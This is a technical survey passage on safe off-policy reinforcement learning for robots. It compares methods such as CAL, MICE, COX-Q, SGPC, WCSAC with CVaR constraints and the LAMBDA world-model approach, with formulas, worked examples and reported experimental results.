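Suppose four critics predict costs of 1.5, 2.0, 2.5 and 3.0 for an action. The mean is 2.25, which is under a limit of 2.5. The standard deviation is 0.56, and adding half of it (k = 0.5) gives an upper estimate of 2.53, just over the limit. Using the upper estimate therefore steers the actor away from actions with uncertain costs as well as those with high costs. Wu and colleagues used four critics for locomotion and six for navigation, with k = 0.5 on all tasks but one.

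A simpler way to be pessimistic is to use the highest of the critics' predictions. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this with four cost critics, so one low prediction is not enough for an action to be treated as safe. Both approaches depend on the critics disagreeing where they are wrong. If the robot has never hit anything in some part of the room, all the critics may predict a cost near zero there, and their predictions will differ little. CAL showed signs of this problem on a button-pressing task with rare costs. Early in training, its upper estimate did not exceed the true cost, which Wu and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of learning from so few cost signals.

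### The price of pessimism

If the upper estimate is at least as high as the true cost, every policy whose estimate is within the limit also has a true cost within the limit. But some safe policies have an upper estimate above the limit, and the best policy may be among them. A robot might go around a gap that it could have driven through safely, or take much longer to learn to use it. Overestimates can also persist longer than underestimates, because a robot that avoids an action collects no data to show that the action is safe.

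CAL addresses this with the augmented Lagrangian, which adds a penalty near the limit that steadies the policy. A steady policy keeps visiting similar states, so the critics get more data there and their predictions converge. The margin k × standard deviation then shrinks without any change to k, and the set of allowed policies grows towards the true limit. In Wu and colleagues' experiments on a simulated hopper and the button task, the standard deviation fell during training while the upper estimate approached the measured cost.

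CAL was tested against three other off-policy methods on simulated navigation and speed-limit tasks, with six seeds per method. On every task, CAL had the best combination of reward and cost after the same number of steps. It also reached about the same reward as the strongest on-policy method on each task, although the on-policy methods trained for 5 million steps, many more than CAL. One on-policy method earned more reward than CAL on several navigation tasks, but no on-policy method satisfied the cost limit on all tasks.

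The ablations indicate how much each part contributes:

- With k = 0, violations rose sharply, and on two button tasks the final policy still broke the limit. A larger k generally lowered the cost, but too large a value held back the reward.
- Without the quadratic penalty, performance oscillated severely. An overly strong penalty slowed the growth in reward, because it punished every move beyond the pessimistic boundary.
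- More critics generally meant a lower cost, though the effect was modest except on a harder task with a car.

CAL also made 20 updates per real step on most tasks, while the other off-policy methods mostly used their lower default rates. This favours CAL, so Wu and colleagues repeated the comparison on two tasks with 1, 10 and 20 updates for each method. More updates improved the other methods' rewards but not their constraint satisfaction. Extra updates can extract more reward from the same data without removing the cost critic's bias.

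CAL's high update rate may not suit robots with rare collision signals. In its speed-limit tasks, the cost was the speed itself, which gives the critics information at every step. Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026) found in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* that when costs were only 0 or 1, many updates per step quickly made CAL too cautious to earn much reward. They ran it with one update per step instead, so their comparisons don't test CAL at its original settings.

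Wu and colleagues also tested CAL outside simulation, on an advertising platform where each policy had to bid for a week before it could change. Over four weeks the platform collected 204.8 million bids from 47,244 advertisers. In the third and fourth weeks, CAL missed the advertisers' target returns in 18% and 17% of cases, while the best of the four other methods missed them in 21% and 19.5%. CAL also brought in more than twice as much in payments as any of the other methods. A robot might also learn in long batches, but its mistakes would have different consequences.

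### MICE: extra cost near remembered dangers

CAL's margin depends on how much the critics disagree, wherever the robot is. Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, instead raise the predicted cost near states where the agent has already been unsafe. Their method, MICE, is built for on-policy learning, where they found the same bias. They compared predicted costs with the average cost over 1,000 episodes for two on-policy algorithms, PID Lagrangian and constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which handles the constraint within each policy update. Both consistently underestimated the cost on several simulated tasks. Using fresh data therefore does not remove the bias, but reusing old data from a replay buffer may make it worse.

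MICE stores the unsafe states that the previous policy visited. For each new state it finds the ten nearest stored states, after compressing all of them with a fixed random projection, and calculates an intrinsic cost:

c_I = √( sum over the ten neighbours of ξ / (distance² + ξ) ), with ξ = 0.001

A neighbour at distance zero adds 1 to the sum, and a neighbour at distance 0.1 adds only 0.09, so the extra cost falls off quickly. MICE normalises the result and puts it into the critic's target:

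y_c = c + β c_I + γ Q_c(s′, a′)

The weight β keeps this exaggeration from becoming permanent. MICE compares the critic's predictions with the discounted costs along recent trajectories, raising β when the predictions are too low and lowering it when they are too high. A further factor shrinks β as training goes on, so the intrinsic cost eventually disappears. Applying the added caution near known dangers and phasing it out limits excess pessimism, but it also gives the robot less protection from dangers it discovers late.

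Gao and colleagues tested MICE in simulation on four navigation and four speed-limit tasks, with six seeds and 10 million steps per run. It violated the constraints much less often than the comparison methods, at similar or higher reward, and its cost predictions were close to the measured values. Replacing the intrinsic cost with a constant lowered the reward. A constant of 5 also led to more violations than a constant of 3, so raising every estimate does not reliably replace raising the right ones. Taking the higher of two cost critics reduced the underestimation but did not remove it, which Gao and colleagues attribute to the two networks changing slowly and remaining correlated.

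The 10 million steps are a serious drawback for learning on hardware. Li and colleagues suggest that the idea could extend to off-policy learning, but MICE relies on keeping each new policy close to the one that filled the memory. A replay buffer mixes data from many older policies, so an off-policy version would need another way to decide which stored dangers are still relevant. The memory is also empty until something has gone wrong. Gao and colleagues propose filling it from existing datasets when unsafe experience is too expensive to collect.

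### Constrained optimistic exploration

Pessimism can stop a robot from ever finding a good safe policy. McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, show this in a small grid maze with two routes to the goal. The short route usually has a low cost but occasionally a very high one, and the long route has a fixed cost within the limit. A risk-averse agent should take the long route. When the high cost was rare enough, the agent they trained took neither route and got stuck. They attribute this to an overestimate of the long route's cost, which the agent never explored enough to correct.

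The ORAC algorithm collects data with a separate policy, which shifts each action towards a high estimate of reward and a low estimate of cost. This makes it more likely to try actions whose outcomes are uncertain, while the policy ORAC is training remains risk-averse. ORAC found the long route. However, the optimism doesn't guarantee that exploration stays within the cost limit, and on a robot the exploring policy controls the motors.

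Li and colleagues' algorithm, COX-Q, adds such a limit. It also shifts the action before the robot carries it out, but it chooses the direction and size of the shift separately. When the predicted cost is under the limit, COX-Q shifts the action towards higher reward. When the predicted cost is over the limit, it combines the directions of higher reward and lower cost. If the combination would reduce the reward or increase the cost, COX-Q uses the nearest direction that does neither.

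The size of the shift depends on how much of the limit remains. If the predicted cost rises by m for each unit of movement in the chosen direction, the largest permitted step is

η* = min( η, (d − Q_c) / m )

where η is the normal maximum. With a limit of 2.5, a predicted cost of 2.0 and m = 0.25, the step can be at most 2. If the robot is already over the limit and the shift would increase the cost, the step is zero. COX-Q also reduces the maximum when recently measured costs are too high, which gives some protection against a wrong prediction.

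To make the predictions less biased, COX-Q trains five cost critics that each predict a range of possible future costs instead of one average. It pools the predicted values and, on speed-limit tasks, discards the lowest few before computing the training target. Discarding values slowed learning too much on navigation tasks, so Li and colleagues kept them all there and updated the actor and the multiplier using a pessimistic estimate from the upper part of the range.

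Li and colleagues ran ten seeds on each of four speed-limit tasks and five navigation tasks. On the speed-limit tasks, COX-Q learned quickly and kept its cost near or below the limit while collecting data, though the paper gives that limit as 5 in one place and 25 in another. Removing the constraint on exploration raised the cost. On the navigation tasks, COX-Q matched or exceeded the rewards of the other methods, and its average prediction error approached zero. But constraining exploration made almost no difference on these tasks. The reward and cost directions conflicted in fewer than 10% of the early steps, and all versions underestimated the cost at the start and broke the limit. Li and colleagues conclude that when costs are rare, the main bottleneck is underestimation rather than exploration. The formula for the step size can't help much if Q_c is wrong, as it tends to be when a robot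 has just begun to learn.

A simulated driving test shows the drawbacks of pessimism more clearly. Each method was trained for about 512,000 steps and then tested on 2,000 runs per scenario. The table gives the number of collisions, then the number of runs in which the car failed to reach its goal within 60 seconds.

| Method | Overtaking | Intersection | T-junction |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC-Lagrangian | 194, 2 | 33, 0 | 55, 0 |
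| CAL | 186, 1 | 23, 1 | 36, 17 |
| ORAC, with COX-Q's critics | 97, 887 | 18, 12 | 28, 86 |
| COX-Q | 99, 0 | 12, 0 | 21, 5 |

In the overtaking scenario, COX-Q collided about as rarely as ORAC but without ORAC's excess caution, which made its car run out of time in 44% of runs. However, COX-Q had more unsafe events than CAL during training. Li and colleagues trained each method only once, so small differences such as 12 against 18 collisions mean little. Even in the best overtaking result, the car collided in about 5% of runs. They attribute this partly to simulated cars that change lanes instantly and without signalling.

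### SGPC: pulling the actor towards a safer action

Liu and colleagues call their method of pulling the actor towards a nearby, safer action the safety-guiding policy constraint (SGPC). Besides damping oscillation, it corrects the critic's offset. From a set of small random changes Δa to the actor's choice, it picks the one that minimises

0.1 × |Δa| + max(0, Q_c(s, a + Δa) − g − d)

where |Δa| is the total size of the change and g is the critic's estimated offset, the gap between its average prediction and the recently measured cost. If the critic is too low by 1 on average, g is −1 and the formula adds 1 back. A single number can correct a uniform error but not a critic that is accurate in open space and wrong next to a pillar.

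A second multiplier sets the strength of the pull towards the changed action. It grows whenever the algorithm finds a safer alternative and, unlike λ, never falls. To try to avoid needless caution, SGPC removes the pull when the critic predicts that the policy is safe. If the policy then drifts back over the limit, the pull returns at full strength. The robot still carries out the actor's original action, so SGPC does not stop an unsafe action when the actor chooses one.

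Choosing the candidate with the lowest predicted cost also creates the bias toward underestimating cost. With 16 candidates and independent errors, the lowest prediction would be about 1.77σ too low. The candidates lie close together, so their errors should be similar and the bias smaller. Liu and colleagues varied the number of candidates from 16 to 1,024 and found no consistent trend in cost, which suggests that this selection was not the main influence on their results. The loss for λ also uses the predicted cost of the changed action, which is lower than that of the action the robot takes, so λ can be too small while the two actions differ.

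They trained for 1 million steps on four of the speed-limit tasks and 3 million on the other tasks, then ran 100 test episodes for each of five seeds. The table shows average reward and average cost for five of the eight tasks, with a cost limit of 25.

| Task | SAC-Lagrangian | SAC with SGPC |
|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot, speed limit | 1,331, 22.1 | 2,886, 7.0 |
| Two-legged walker, speed limit | 921, 27.1 | 2,831, 1.5 |
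| Point robot, reach goals | 20.6, 21.3 | 25.6, 12.6 |
| Car, reach goals | 34.8, 25.9 | 31.8, 13.0 |
| Point robot, press buttons | 32.6, 26.9 | 29.4, 14.4 |

The large gains on the first two tasks come partly from runs in which plain SAC-Lagrangian failed to learn. On the last two tasks, SGPC halved the cost but earned 9 to 10% less reward, and it left almost half of the allowed cost unused. It was even more conservative under tighter limits. On the point robot's goal task with a limit of 15, SGPC earned a reward of 19.4 at a cost of 4.1, while a PID-controlled version of TD3 earned 24.4 at a cost of 11.5. Liu and colleagues did not compare SGPC with CAL or COX-Q, so their results don't show which correction gives up the least reward for a given level of safety.

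## Worst-case soft actor-critic: constraining the tail of the cost instead of its average

Even when a cost critic predicts the average cost correctly, some episodes can far exceed the limit. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) gives the example of two robots with a limit of 25 unsafe steps per episode. The first brushes against an obstacle for 10 steps in every episode. The second has no unsafe steps in 90 of every 100 episodes but spends 100 steps in contact with an obstacle in each of the other 10. Both average 10 unsafe steps per episode, so a limit on the average lets λ fall equally fast for both. But if a motor burns out after a second of stalling, only the second robot will destroy it.

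Yang, Simão and colleagues (2021) proposed worst-case soft actor-critic (WCSAC), an off-policy algorithm that limits the worst outcomes instead of the average cost. It keeps the actor, replay buffer and multiplier of SAC-Lagrangian but changes what the cost critic learns.

### Conditional value at risk

WCSAC constrains the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost over the worst fraction α of outcomes:

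CVaR_α(C) = (1/α) ∫ F⁻¹(u) du, for u from 1 − α to 1

Here F⁻¹(u) is the cost that a fraction u of outcomes do not exceed. At α = 1 the CVaR is the ordinary average, and a smaller α means more caution. At α = 0.1 the first robot has a CVaR of 10 and the second a CVaR of 100.

A limit on the average cost bounds the tail only loosely. Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya (2026) prove in *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* that when costs are never negative, the CVaR can be as high as the average divided by α. It reaches that value when all the cost falls in the worst fraction α of episodes, as it does for the second robot at α = 0.1.

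The spread of costs comes from randomness in the environment and in the policy's actions. It differs from the disagreement among critics that CAL uses, which reflects uncertainty about the average cost and should shrink as data accumulate. More data improve the estimate of the spread but don't remove it.

### A critic for the mean and the variance

WCSAC assumes that the future cost from each state and action follows a normal (Gaussian) distribution, so that a mean Q_c and a variance V_c describe it completely. One network learns each. The mean has the same target as before, c + γ Q_c(s′, a′). The variance target follows from squaring the future cost, c + γC′, and subtracting the squared mean:

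y_V = c² + 2γ c Q_c(s′, a′) + γ² [ V_c(s′, a′) + Q_c(s′, a′)² ] − Q_c(s, a)²

Suppose a robot on a slippery floor is equally likely to slide towards a pillar, where its future cost has mean 4 and variance 1, or stay in the open, where both are 0. Without discounting, the mean future cost before the slide is 2. The mean squared future cost is half of 1 + 4², or 8.5, and subtracting 2² leaves a variance of 4.5. Most of this comes from the gap between the two possible means rather than from the variance near the pillar.

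To train the networks, Yang and colleagues use the squared 2-Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one distribution must shift to match another. For two normal distributions it reduces to

loss = (Q_c − y_Q)² + (√V_c − √y_V)²

where y_Q is the target for the mean. The second term has a weakness when the algorithm computes targets from single stored transitions. In the example, a slide towards the pillar gives a variance target of 13, but staying in the open gives −4, which has no real square root. If the algorithm replaces −4 with zero, the predicted standard deviation settles at the average of √13 and 0, about 1.8, although the correct value is 2.1. The critic can thus underestimate the spread even after seeing both outcomes equally often.

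### From the spread to the penalty

For a normal distribution the CVaR has a closed form:

CVaR_α = Q_c + [ φ(Φ⁻¹(α)) / α ] × √V_c

where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ its cumulative distribution function. The factor in brackets depends only on α, so the designer's choice of α fixes how many standard deviations the algorithm adds to the mean. The table applies the formula to a policy with a mean cost of 15, a standard deviation of 8 and a limit of 25.

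| α | Standard deviations added | CVaR | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 15.0 | yes |
| 0.9 | 0.20 | 16.6 | yes |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 21.4 | yes |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 29.0 | no |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 36.3 | no |

To satisfy the limit at α = 0.1, the policy must lower its mean cost to about 11, lower the standard deviation of its cost to about 5.7, or reduce both by smaller amounts.

The CVaR then replaces the mean in the two updates that involve safety. With β for the temperature of SAC, since α now stands for the risk level, they are:

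actor loss = mean of [ β log π(a|s) − min(Q₁(s, a), Q₂(s, a)) + λ CVaR_α(s, a) ]

multiplier loss = λ × mean over stored states of [ d − CVaR_α(s, a) ]

The actor can now reduce its loss by choosing actions with a more predictable cost, such as giving a moving obstacle more room, even if the average cost stays the same. When α = 1, the algorithm is identical to SAC-Lagrangian.

This CVaR measures the tail of the discounted cost from one state onwards, rather than of the cost per episode, and the multiplier averages it over the replay buffer. Yang and colleagues convert the episode limit into discounted units by assuming that cost is spread evenly over the episode, so a limit of 25 becomes about 2.5. A severe accident violates this assumption. A robot about to spend 250 steps in a row in contact with an obstacle has a discounted future cost of 92, but 300 steps earlier the same accident adds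 only 4.5. The critic therefore gives much more weight to imminent accidents than to distant ones.

### Results with the Gaussian critic

Yang and colleagues first tested WCSAC on a simulated Point robot with a fixed goal, a fixed hazard and a cost limit of 15. They trained each method for 3 million steps with three seeds and then ran 300 test episodes.

| Method | Average cost | Worst half | Worst tenth | Return |
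|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC-Lagrangian | 14.3 | 28.6 | 141.8 | 0.27 |
| WCSAC, α = 0.9 | 4.2 | 8.4 | 31.4 | 0.56 |
| WCSAC, α = 0.5 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 17.9 | 0.19 |
| WCSAC, α = 0.1 | 1.4 | 2.9 | 14.3 | −0.43 |

SAC-Lagrangian kept its average cost within the limit, but its worst tenth of episodes averaged more than nine times that limit. Only worst-case soft actor-critic with α = 0.1 brought the average cost of the worst tenth below 15, and it had the lowest return of the four agents.

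The same results suggest that episode costs are not normally distributed. For SAC-Lagrangian, the worst 30 of the 300 episodes account for 99% of the total cost, so nearly all the others have almost none. Suppose each of those 30 episodes had a cost of 142 and the rest had zero. The standard deviation would be about 43, and the Gaussian formula at α = 0.1 would give a CVaR of about 89, although the true value is 142. In general, the true CVaR at α = 0.1 can be as much as 3 standard deviations above the mean, but the formula always adds 1.75.

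The formula can also overestimate CVaR. If an accident of the same size happens once in 100 episodes, the true CVaR at α = 0.1 is about 14, but the formula gives 26. Mostly-zero costs can therefore make WCSAC's constraint too loose or too strict, depending on how often accidents happen relative to α.

### Learning quantiles instead

Yang, Simão and colleagues (2022), in *Safety-constrained reinforcement learning with a distributional safety critic*, replaced the Gaussian critic with an implicit quantile network. Its input includes a fraction τ between 0 and 1, and its output C_τ(s, a) is the cost that future outcomes stay below with probability τ. For random fractions τ and τ′, training compares a prediction with a target:

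δ = c + γ C_τ′(s′, a′) − C_τ(s, a)

The loss weights the error by τ when the prediction is too low and by 1 − τ when it is too high. At τ = 0.9, the loss penalizes an underestimate nine times as heavily as an equally large overestimate, which pushes the prediction up until only about a tenth of the outcomes lie above it. The CVaR is the average of several predictions with τ drawn between 1 − α and 1. The network can represent a large chance of zero cost together with a small chance of a very high one. Yang and colleagues smooth the loss near zero to make training easier and note that this may bias the estimated distribution.

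They compared the two critics in a toy game in which a spy chooses between safer and riskier missions. When the distribution of total costs had one peak, both critics kept the worst tenth within the limit. In a second version, unsuccessful spies retired early and the distribution had two separate peaks. The Gaussian critic then exceeded the limit at α = 0.1, while the quantile critic stayed within it at every risk level they tried.

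On two harder Safety Gym tasks, they trained ten seeds per method for 4.5 million steps with a cost limit of 25. Each cell gives the return, the average cost, and the average cost over the worst half of test episodes.

| Method | Point robot, reach goals | Car, press buttons |
|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 17.8, 24.5, 30.1 | 0.5, 26.2, 35.1 |
| Gaussian critic, α = 1 | 23.1, 40.4, 61.2 | 11.5, 65.0, 80.9 |
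| Gaussian critic, α = 0.5 | 19.5, 37.2, 38.3 | 7.1, 58.5, 63.0 |
| Quantile critic, α = 1 | 15.5, 23.4, 28.7 | 1.4, 24.0, 32.3 |
| Quantile critic, α = 0.5 | 9.2, 20.8, 22.6 | 0.6, 16.0, 20.1 |

Only the quantile critic at α = 0.5 kept the worst half of episodes within the limit. The Gaussian version also failed at α = 1, where it uses only the mean, so the shape of the distribution can't be the whole explanation. Its multiplier soon settled at a small value, apparently because the critic wrongly predicted that the policy was safe. Adding standard deviations to a mean that is too low doesn't solve this underestimation problem, which also appeared earlier. Yang and colleagues suggest that quantile regression helped by improving exploration and avoiding overfitting, but they did not test this.

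Making the policy safer also eliminated most of its reward. On the car task, SAC without a constraint earned a return of 21.4, while the safest version of WCSAC earned 0.6.

### A trust region instead of a multiplier

*Efficient Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trust Region Conditional Value at Risk* (Kim and Oh, 2022) keeps the Gaussian formula but drops the multiplier. At each update, its algorithm, off-policy TRC, looks for the policy with the highest estimated return among those that meet the CVaR limit and stay close to the current policy. If it finds none, it uses that update only to reduce the CVaR.

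The difficulty is estimating the CVaR of a new policy π′ from data that older policies collected. Off-policy TRC starts from the expected cost of the current policy π, which it measures on fresh data, and adds a correction from the replay buffer:

J_c(π′) ≈ J_c(π) + 1/(1 − γ) × mean over stored steps of [ π′(a|s) / μ(a|s) ] A_c(s, a)

Here μ is the policy that collected the data, and A_c(s, a) is the extra future cost of action a compared with what π would usually do. The ratio gives more weight to stored actions that the new policy would choose more often than μ did. A similar estimate of the expected squared cost gives the variance, and the closed form converts the mean and variance into a CVaR.

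Kim and Oh prove that the error of this estimate is at most a constant times the product of two distances, from π′ to π and from π′ to μ. Their algorithm therefore takes smaller steps as the current policy moves away from the stored data. If D measures that gap and δ is the normal maximum step, both as KL divergences (a measure of how much two policies' action probabilities differ), the permitted step is

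δ + D/2 − √( D (δ + D/4) )

With the paper's δ of 0.001, a gap of 0.001 cuts the permitted step to 0.00038, and a gap of 0.01 cuts it to 0.00008. The practical algorithm omits the error terms from the update because they would make the steps too small. The proof therefore motivates the method but doesn't guarantee that each update is safe.

Kim and Oh compared off-policy TRC with WCSAC on three Safety Gym tasks and on a simulated Jackal, a wheeled robot, with five seeds each. Off-policy TRC had the highest scores and the fewest violations during training. WCSAC scored low on every task, and on the four-legged Doggo and the Jackal it learned to stand still. Both methods use the same Gaussian formula, which suggests that the difference comes from how WCSAC enforces the constraint. Kim and Oh attribute it to the multiplier, which can grow so large after many early violations that the policy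 becomes far too cautious.

They also replaced the usual cost of 0 or 1 with one that rises smoothly near an obstacle. The smooth cost probably suits a Gaussian critic better, but the experiments don't show how well off-policy TRC would handle rare collision signals. The Jackal learned only in simulation, then completed ten real-world test episodes without a failure.

### Safe Langevin SAC and the measured tail

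Keswani and colleagues locate a different weakness in WCSAC's multiplier. If the critic underestimates the tail early on, λ stays too small and the robot keeps violating the constraint. Their algorithm, Safe Langevin SAC, still uses a quantile critic to steer the actor, but it updates λ from the costs of recent episodes:

λ ← max(0, λ + η (CVaR_α of recent episode costs − d))

As with OmniSafe's multiplier, an underestimate by the cost critic can still distort the actor's training but no longer lowers λ. "Langevin" refers to random noise that the algorithm adds when training its six reward critics, to keep them from converging on the same errors. Keswani and colleagues also tried adding this noise to the cost critic, but dropped it there because it made training less stable.

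In tests on ten simulated Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with five seeds, α = 0.5 and a cost limit of 25, Safe Langevin SAC's average cost was below the limit on all ten tasks, and quantile WCSAC's was below it on nine. When a car had to reach goals, Safe Langevin SAC had a return of 22.2 with a cost of 10.1, and WCSAC had a return of 10.3 with a cost of 6.8. This fits the idea that WCSAC can be needlessly cautious, but the two algorithms also differ in their reward critics. The main comparison gives only average costs, so it doesn't establish that either method controls the tail.

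### When the tail can be controlled

Tetteh and Fleming measured the tail directly, as the average cost of the ten worst episodes out of 100. They began with five standard algorithms on three simulated navigation tasks with a cost limit of 25. The average cost of the worst tenth was between 4.4 and 18.2 times the limit. On the Point robot's goal task, SAC-Lagrangian had an average cost of 48 overall and 116 in the worst tenth.

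They then tried four kinds of stricter constraint, including a quantile critic similar to WCSAC's and a multiplier based on the worst recent episode. On the goal task, none of the 16 constrained policies they evaluated kept the cost of the worst tenth of episodes within the limit. As the penalties increased, return fell towards zero, while the cost of the worst tenth stayed above about 130 and often rose. This may be because a robot that stops trying to reach its goal can also stop inside a hazard zone. In a single run with two hazards, 94 of 100 episodes were safe and the return was slightly negative, but the six unsafe episodes must have averaged at least 177 unsafe steps each.

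These results are hard to reconcile with those the 2022 paper reports for the quantile version of WCSAC. In that paper, the average cost on the Point robot's goal task was 20.8 overall and 22.6 in the worst half, so the worst tenth can have averaged at most 37. Yang and colleagues trained for 4.5 million steps, several times longer than Tetteh and Fleming, and used an older version of the benchmark and a milder α. It is unclear which of these differences matters.

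Tail control was much easier on locomotion tasks with a speed limit. Tetteh and Fleming's own algorithm, which combines a quantile critic with optimistic exploration, kept the worst tenth within the limit on every seed in three of four tasks. It failed on all four navigation tasks in the same comparison. They also ran WCSAC with a Gaussian critic, α = 0.1 and three seeds on the locomotion tasks:

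| Task | Return | Worst tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 2,756 | 0 |
| Four-legged robot | −683 | 4.5 |
| Two-legged walker | 481 | 34.3 |
| Hopper | 1,016 | 179.8 |

Only the half-cheetah learned its task while staying within the limit. The four-legged robot stayed within the limit but did not learn its task. However, these runs held λ fixed at 5 on every task, so they test WCSAC's critic but not its ability to adjust the penalty.

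A tail constraint may not be necessary on such tasks. When Tetteh and Fleming made their own algorithm penalise the average cost instead of the CVaR, the half-cheetah and the hopper still kept the worst tenth within the limit on every seed, and the hopper earned more reward. In single runs, SAC-Lagrangian also kept the tail safe on both robots once its average limit was low enough (10 for the half-cheetah and 5 for the hopper). A designer could try this simpler remedy first, although on the half-cheetah it earned about 40% less return than the more elaborate algorithm.

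Tetteh and Fleming suggest that the tail is controllable when the robot can reliably complete an episode both safely and successfully. With their algorithm, the robot did this in nearly every half-cheetah and walker episode they examined. On the Point robot's button task, only 7% of episodes were safe, and on a harder goal task the safe episodes earned almost no reward. A robot with a speed limit can comply by slowing down slightly in every state, but one that must cross a crowded floor may have no equally simple option. At least one method controlled the tail on each locomotion task, and none did on any navigation task, so other differences between the two kinds of task could also explain the results.

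### Caution before the tail has been sampled

On hardware, WCSAC's tail estimate is least accurate early in training, when the method relies on it most. Suppose a policy has a severe accident in one episode out of 50. After 20 episodes, or about seven minutes of motion at 50 steps a second, there is a two-in-three chance that the replay buffer contains no such accident. Choosing a smaller α doesn't help in that case, because the critic still has no data on severe accidents.

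Keswani and colleagues prove that the error in the estimated CVaR is at most 1/√α times the critic's root-mean-square error over all quantiles. This limit is 1.4 times the root-mean-square error at α = 0.5, 3.2 times at α = 0.1, and 10 times at α = 0.01. They argue that the root-mean-square error is small in practice because the critic's training loss falls quickly. But that loss compares the critic with targets built from its own predictions and the stored data, so a critic trained on data without accidents can have a very low loss and still be wrong about the tail.

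Measured episode costs avoid this problem but are scarce. With ten recent episodes and α = 0.1, the measured CVaR is the cost of the single worst episode, so λ can jump after one accident and drop again ten episodes later. Safe Langevin SAC holds λ fixed for its first 100,000 steps, which would be 33 minutes on the robot, so accidents during that time cannot change it.

Too much caution early on can also stop the robot from learning, which may be why WCSAC's robots stayed motionless in Kim and Oh's experiments. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that WCSAC cannot ensure safe training and focuses on the final policy.

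*Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (Jiang, Mai and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that counts cost instead of predicting its distribution. The method adds the cost so far in the episode to the state and subtracts a penalty from the reward once the total passes the limit. If the penalty is proportional to the excess, the best policy also solves a problem that limits the expected excess per episode. Because the state includes the running total, the robot can become more careful as the total nears the limit. But it must still learn which actions lead to the penalty, and for a rare accident that again requires examples. Tetteh and Fleming included a related method, with four settings, among their stricter constraints, and it did not control the tail on the goal task either.

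## LAMBDA: learning from violations imagined in an uncertain world model

A cost critic learns from recorded transitions, so a robot may have to hit a pillar many times, in many ways, before the critic predicts such collisions well. A world model can learn more from each collision. After a slow one, it may be able to predict a fast one or one from another angle, and the policy can practise avoiding both inside the model. LAMBDA (Lagrangian model-based agent), developed by As and colleagues, uses this idea. Because a learned model is sometimes wrong, LAMBDA samples several plausible versions of it and trains the policy to stay within the cost limit in the version that predicts the highest cost.

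### Fitting the world model

A camera image leaves out the robot's speed and everything behind it, so the model has to remember earlier images. LAMBDA uses the recurrent state-space model, which Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels*, developed for planning from camera images. At each step t, the model updates a summary of the situation that has two parts:

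memory: h_t = f(h_{t−1}, z_{t−1}, a_{t−1})

random part: z_t ~ p(z_t | h_t) before the image arrives, z_t ~ q(z_t | h_t, o_t) afterwards

Here f is a recurrent neural network, a_{t−1} is the last action and o_t is the new image. The random part represents what the model can't predict, such as which way a moving obstacle will turn. Hafner and colleagues found that good planning needed both parts. A purely random state has trouble carrying information over several steps. If the state is purely deterministic, it can represent only one future, which makes the model's mistakes easy for a planner to exploit.

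Further networks predict the image, the reward r_t and the cost c_t from h_t and z_t. The algorithm trains everything together on stored sequences, by minimising

−log p(o_t) − log p(r_t) − log p(c_t) + KL[ q(z_t | h_t, o_t) ‖ p(z_t | h_t) ]

The first three terms penalise the model for giving a low probability to what the robot recorded. The image term provides a training signal at every step, even when reward and cost are both zero. The KL divergence measures the difference between the model's prediction before it receives an image and its estimate afterwards. Reducing this difference prepares the model for imagined rollouts, which rely on predictions without images.

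Since the cost is 0 or 1, LAMBDA's cost network is a classifier that estimates the probability that a step is unsafe. Unsafe steps become rarer as the policy improves. If 98 of every 100 steps are safe, a classifier can score well by always predicting safety, so As and colleagues give the unsafe steps more weight in the loss.

### Training the policy on imagined rollouts

LAMBDA trains its policy in the same way as Dreamer. *Dream to Control* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2019) introduced Dreamer for tasks without a safety constraint. LAMBDA takes a state from a stored sequence, selects an action with the current policy, predicts the next state with the model, and continues for 15 imagined steps. It repeats each action for two environment steps, so a rollout covers 30 environment steps, or 0.6 seconds at 50 steps a second.

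That is too short to show most consequences of an action, so a critic v estimates what comes after. For the first n imagined steps,

V(n) = r_0 + γ r_1 + … + γ^(n−1) r_{n−1} + γ^n v(s_n)

The algorithm averages these estimates over different values of n to balance errors in the model against errors in the critic. A cost critic does the same with predicted costs. Both critics learn from imagined rollouts, so the model's errors carry over into their estimates.

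The policy learns from gradients that pass through the model. If an imagined robot drives towards a pillar and the classifier predicts an 80% chance of a collision at step 6, the algorithm can compute how braking slightly harder at step 3 would change that probability, because every link between the two is a differentiable network. It can also differentiate through random draws, because it writes each one as a mean plus a spread times fixed noise. SAC-Lagrangian also differentiates its critics, but only with respect to the current action, because it has no model through which to follow that action's effects from one state to the next.

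### Earlier methods and the problem of model error

In *Safe Continuous Control with Constrained Model-Based Policy Optimization*, Zanger, Daaboul and Zöllner (2021) train an ensemble of models and measure how much their predictions differ, much as CAL does with its cost critics. When the predictions differ too much, their algorithm mixes in more real data and shortens the imagined rollouts to keep the policy from exploiting the models' errors. It then updates the policy with CPO. On simulated locomotion tasks, the algorithm performed as well as model-free methods while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and it satisfied the constraints about equally well.

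In *Model-based Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning via a Constrained Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithm*, Jayant and Bhatnagar (2022) present MBPPO-Lagrangian, which collects real data, fits an ensemble of networks, and then runs PPO-Lagrangian on imagined rollouts, using a randomly chosen network for each step. It continues as long as the new policy earns more reward than the old one in a large enough share of the networks, and otherwise collects more data on the robot.

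Jayant and Bhatnagar point out that this approach can miss constraint violations. They use rollouts much shorter than a real episode because prediction errors accumulate, but a shorter rollout also accumulates less cost. In a rollout a tenth as long, a policy that takes 50 unsafe steps per episode may take only 5, well below their limit of 18. Reducing the limit proportionally, to 1.8, still led to violations because the model's cost predictions were also wrong. They tightened the limit further by a factor that the designer has to tune, but the reward fell when they made it too strict.

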